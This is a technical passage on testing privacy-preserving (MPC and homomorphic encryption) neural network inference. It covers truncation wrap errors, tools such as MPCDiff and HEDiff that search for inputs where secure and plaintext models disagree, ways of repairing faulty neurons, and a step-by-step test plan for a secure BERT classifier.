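The three- and four-server versions gave results within a percentage point of each other. Another common setting, 13 fractional bits in a 32-bit ring, was also unsuitable because truncating a product of size 1 fails one time in 64.

The last column shows the results with the correction that Zhou and colleagues propose, which truncates both factors before multiplying them. This is equivalent to halving the number of fractional bits, so the recovered accuracy also shows that these networks did not need 26 fractional bits.

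The servers can also remove the wrap error without exchanging messages by keeping the truncated result modulo 2^(L−f), because the error is always a multiple of 2^(L−f). In the earlier example with mask 224, the wrong result was −12, which is 4 modulo 16. The result is then in a smaller ring, so the servers cannot use it directly in the next multiplication, but it is enough to find the sign that ReLU needs. Zhou and colleagues report that using 15 bits of the input left accuracy unchanged and that using 7 bits reduced it by about 0.2 per cent.

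Running the same input twice would have been a simple check on Piranha's masks. With random masks, the last bits of the two results should differ somewhere. If they never differ, either the protocol is exact or the masks are not random.

Even correct code can pass a small test and fail in large-scale use. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training run with over 7 billion secure multiplications, in which wrong truncations caused problems that earlier, smaller implementations had not faced. Errors after a dot product did little harm because the activation function pushed the wrong value back into a reasonable range, but nothing similar limits an error in a weight update.

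### Searching for inputs that diverge

A benchmark contains mostly ordinary inputs, so it may include few on which the secure and plaintext models disagree. *MPCDIFF* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2024) presents a tool that searches for such inputs. It takes a test input, measures the distance between the two models' output probabilities, and makes ten copies with a little random noise added. If the two models give a copy different labels, the tool saves it. If the labels agree but the distance has grown, the tool queues the copy for further changes. Repeating this pushes inputs towards larger disagreements. Limits on the noise keep the inputs realistic. For images of digits, the average change was about 0.002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

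Pang and colleagues tested three frameworks, CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and PySyft. On each, they ran the digit classifier LeNet and two smaller networks for tables of bank data. One predicts whether a client will miss a credit payment, and the other predicts whether a client will open a deposit account. All the networks used sigmoid or GELU activation functions and a precision setting of 12. Over about ten days, their testing tool tried about 135,000 altered inputs and found 1,055 that the plaintext model classified correctly and the secure model did not.

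In each cell below, the first number is how many seeds received different labels before any alteration, out of 2,000 for LeNet and 1,000 for the others. The second is the share of the inputs found by the tool that a first repair corrected.

| Framework | LeNet, digits | Credit payments | Bank deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | 32 / 49% | 2 / 87% | 1 / 72% |
| TF-Encrypted | 41 / 15% | 12 / 57% | 2 / 89% |
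| PySyft | 18 / 22% | 2 / 68% | 1 / 97% |

The seed counts also cast doubt on the paper's accuracy comparison. On credit payments, accuracy is 82.93 per cent in plaintext and 80.70 under CrypTen, but a difference of two labels in 1,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.2 points. All the secure scores on this task are multiples of 0.1, as expected from a test on 1,000 items, but 82.93 is not. The two scores therefore probably come from different sets of items, and most of the gap is likely sampling error.

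Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Understanding Deviation Behaviors in FHE-hardened Machine Learning Models*, adapted the search to homomorphic encryption, where one prediction can take half a minute. Their tool, HEDiff, searches mostly on the plaintext model. It picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the top two logits, uses gradients to shrink the gap further, and only then runs the encrypted model. On one network for bank data, 200 seeds and 1,000 alterations gave 135 divergent inputs, compared with 3 when the seeds and alterations were both random. Across three frameworks and twelve combinations of network and data, HEDiff found about 2,500 divergent inputs, although encrypted and plaintext accuracy were usually almost equal.

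In one example, the plaintext logits for the digits 4 and 9 were 2.95 and 2.80, and the encrypted ones were 2.75 and 2.89. Errors of 0.20 and 0.09 reversed the original gap of 0.15.

The number of inputs found with mismatched labels is a poor measure of how often a system fails, because longer searches find more of them. Any inexact system changes the labels of some inputs near its decision boundaries, and HEDiff searches for such inputs. On unaltered training data, Peng and colleagues found different labels for between 0 and 3.5 per cent of items. Pang and colleagues report how far each altered input moved, but not the gap between its top two plaintext scores, which would help to separate faults from near-ties.

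### Locating and repairing the cause

MPCDiff traces the disagreements to individual neurons by scoring them. For each divergent input, it compares every non-linear neuron's output in the two models. The third of neurons with the largest differences gain a point, and the third with the smallest lose one. It treats the neurons with the highest totals across all divergent inputs as the most likely sources of the disagreements.

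The repair makes the functions of these neurons more accurate. In CrypTen, for example, it raises the settings for the exponential and reciprocal approximations from 6 to 9. The first repair treated 40 neurons per network and corrected the shares shown in the table. It changed accuracy on ordinary test items by at most half a point. Pang and colleagues then raised the precision setting to 16 and repeated the search and the vote. Treating 150 of the 6,734 non-linear operations in CrypTen's LeNet raised accuracy on the divergent inputs by 80 percentage points.

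Before the repairs, a direct attack on the secure LeNet used 275,700 queries to produce 100 altered images that fooled it, 57 of which did not fool the plaintext model. After 250 neurons were given better approximations, the same number of queries produced 19 such images, 3 of which fooled only the secure model. A new search on the repaired networks still found divergent inputs, though usually far fewer. For CrypTen's deposit network, the number fell from 17 to 6, and only after the repair covered all 250 of its GELU neurons.

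The reported overhead of the repairs, about 0.01 per cent for those 150 neurons, is probably too low. Pang and colleagues calculated it as a ratio of iteration counts and did not measure running time. Servers normally evaluate all the sigmoids of a layer at once, so one neuron that needs 18 iterations instead of 12 would delay the whole layer. The repairs also reveal some information, because the data owner can see which neurons use more accurate functions and infer that those neurons matter.

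Pang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that errors cannot vanish in the network, because multiplying by a matrix shrinks an error by at most a factor given by the matrix's smallest singular value. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, as in all of LeNet's fully connected layers. For instance, a row of weights (1, −1) turns an error of (0.1, 0.1) into zero. Agreement at the output therefore does not prove that every layer is accurate.

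Using the vote also means assuming that the disagreement comes from approximation or ordinary rounding. It could instead come from a wrap error, which depends on the random masks and may not recur. Rerunning every divergent input with new masks would separate wrap errors from the other causes.

### What ordinary tests miss

The simplest test is to sweep the number of fractional bits and plot accuracy. In a sound implementation, accuracy plateaus between settings with too little precision and settings with too little headroom. In MPCDiff's sweep from 12 to 32 bits, CrypTen and PySyft did best on the divergent inputs with 15 to 17 bits, and their accuracy on ordinary test items collapsed above 18. TF-Encrypted's settings are not directly comparable because they are exponents of 3, so 12 corresponds to about 19 bits and 18, the highest setting it can run, to more than 28.

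A sweep can also show a plateau that does not exist in real use, as it would have with Piranha's fixed mask. Calculating the slack separately guards against this. According to *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025), a truncation failure rate of 2^−k requires k extra bits beyond twice the width of the values. With 5 integer bits in a 64-bit ring, 16 fractional bits leave k = 22, 20 bits leave 14, and 26 bits leave only 2. A plateau that extends far into the range where k is small suggests that the test code is not drawing random masks.

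A plaintext simulation can cover a full benchmark quickly, but it reproduces only the errors programmed into it. It will miss overflow, for example, if it stores intermediate results in integers wider than the ring's elements. If the simulation and the secure run come from the same compiler, a compiler fault can make both wrong in the same way, so the simulation also needs a comparison with an independent floating-point program.

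To find where an error begins, developers can reveal the activations after every layer and compare them with the plaintext values. This is acceptable only on test data, because it exposes those values. Peng and colleagues avoid it for homomorphic encryption because of the extra computation. The test should record the maximum error as well as the mean, because one large error may barely change the mean. In a layer with 128 tokens and 768 numbers per token, one entry that is off by 10 adds only 0.0001 to the mean error. When layers are compared in sequence, the error measured at each layer also includes error from earlier layers. Developers can measure only the new error by starting each layer from shares of the exact plaintext activations.

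Developers can also test one approximation at a time. Yubeaton and colleagues plotted approximations of the reciprocal and the inverse square root alongside PyTorch's versions for different numbers of Newton iterations, using inputs up to 10 in steps of 0.1. Such a plot shows quickly whether the iteration converges. But it has no points above 10 or between 0 and 0.1, where the reciprocal grows without limit as the input approaches 0. It also can't reveal an error in how the parts fit together, such as Iron's misplaced scale factor.

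Inputs outside the fitted range need their own test, since a benchmark may contain none. The plaintext model can quickly process a large collection of varied text, including other languages, code and repeated words, while a program records the smallest and largest input to each non-linear function. Developers can then run the texts that produced the most extreme inputs through the secure implementation. This test still misses any inputs more extreme than those the collection produces.

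### A test sequence for a small transformer

Suppose two servers run a 12-block BERT classifier for film reviews, using local truncation in a 64-bit ring with 16 fractional bits. The validation set has 872 sentences. The following order puts the fast tests first.

1. Run the floating-point model twice in 32-bit arithmetic. Save the logits, the activations after each block, and the range of inputs to every non-linear function on the validation set and on a million other sentences. The two runs give the noise floor, and the ranges show whether the approximations cover realistic inputs.

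2. Test each approximated function alone across its recorded range, on a fine grid that includes the breakpoints and some values beyond both ends. Wrong coefficients and poor starting guesses will show up here.

3. Put the approximated functions into the floating-point model, one at a time and then together, and count flips on all 872 sentences. This shows which replacement changes answers, with no fixed-point error involved.

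4. Simulate the fixed-point program with 64-bit integers that wrap around, and sweep from 8 to 24 fractional bits. If 16 bits lies near the edge of the plateau, the format leaves little room for unusual inputs.

5. Test the truncation routine alone. A product of size 1 fails only once in 4.3 billion attempts at this precision, too rarely to observe. Numbers of 2^50 units should fail once in 16,384, so a million of them should give about 61 wrap errors. A result of zero would expose a fixed mask like Piranha's, and a result in the hundreds would suggest a fault in the routine.

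6. Run the real protocol on a few sentences and compare every block with the simulation, starting each block from the simulation's own activations. Differences of a few units are normal after random truncation, though later operations can magnify them. A sudden jump in one block points to a coding or compiler fault there. Repeating a run should change some of the last bits.

7. Run all 872 sentences securely and list each flip with its plaintext logit gap. At the 2.55 minutes per input that BumbleBee needs for BERT-base, this takes about 37 hours. Flips at narrow gaps are expected. For a flip at a wide gap, rerun the sentence with new masks: if the answer returns to normal, a wrap error is likely, and if it does not, the approximations or the code are at fault.

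8. From the million other sentences, run the 200 with the narrowest gaps and the 200 with the most extreme function inputs, which takes another 17 hours. The narrow gaps show how far the decision boundary has moved, and the extreme inputs show whether an approximation fails outside its range. MPCDiff's random noise does not carry over directly, because words are discrete, but a tool could swap single words in these sentences and keep the versions on which the two models' logits differ most.
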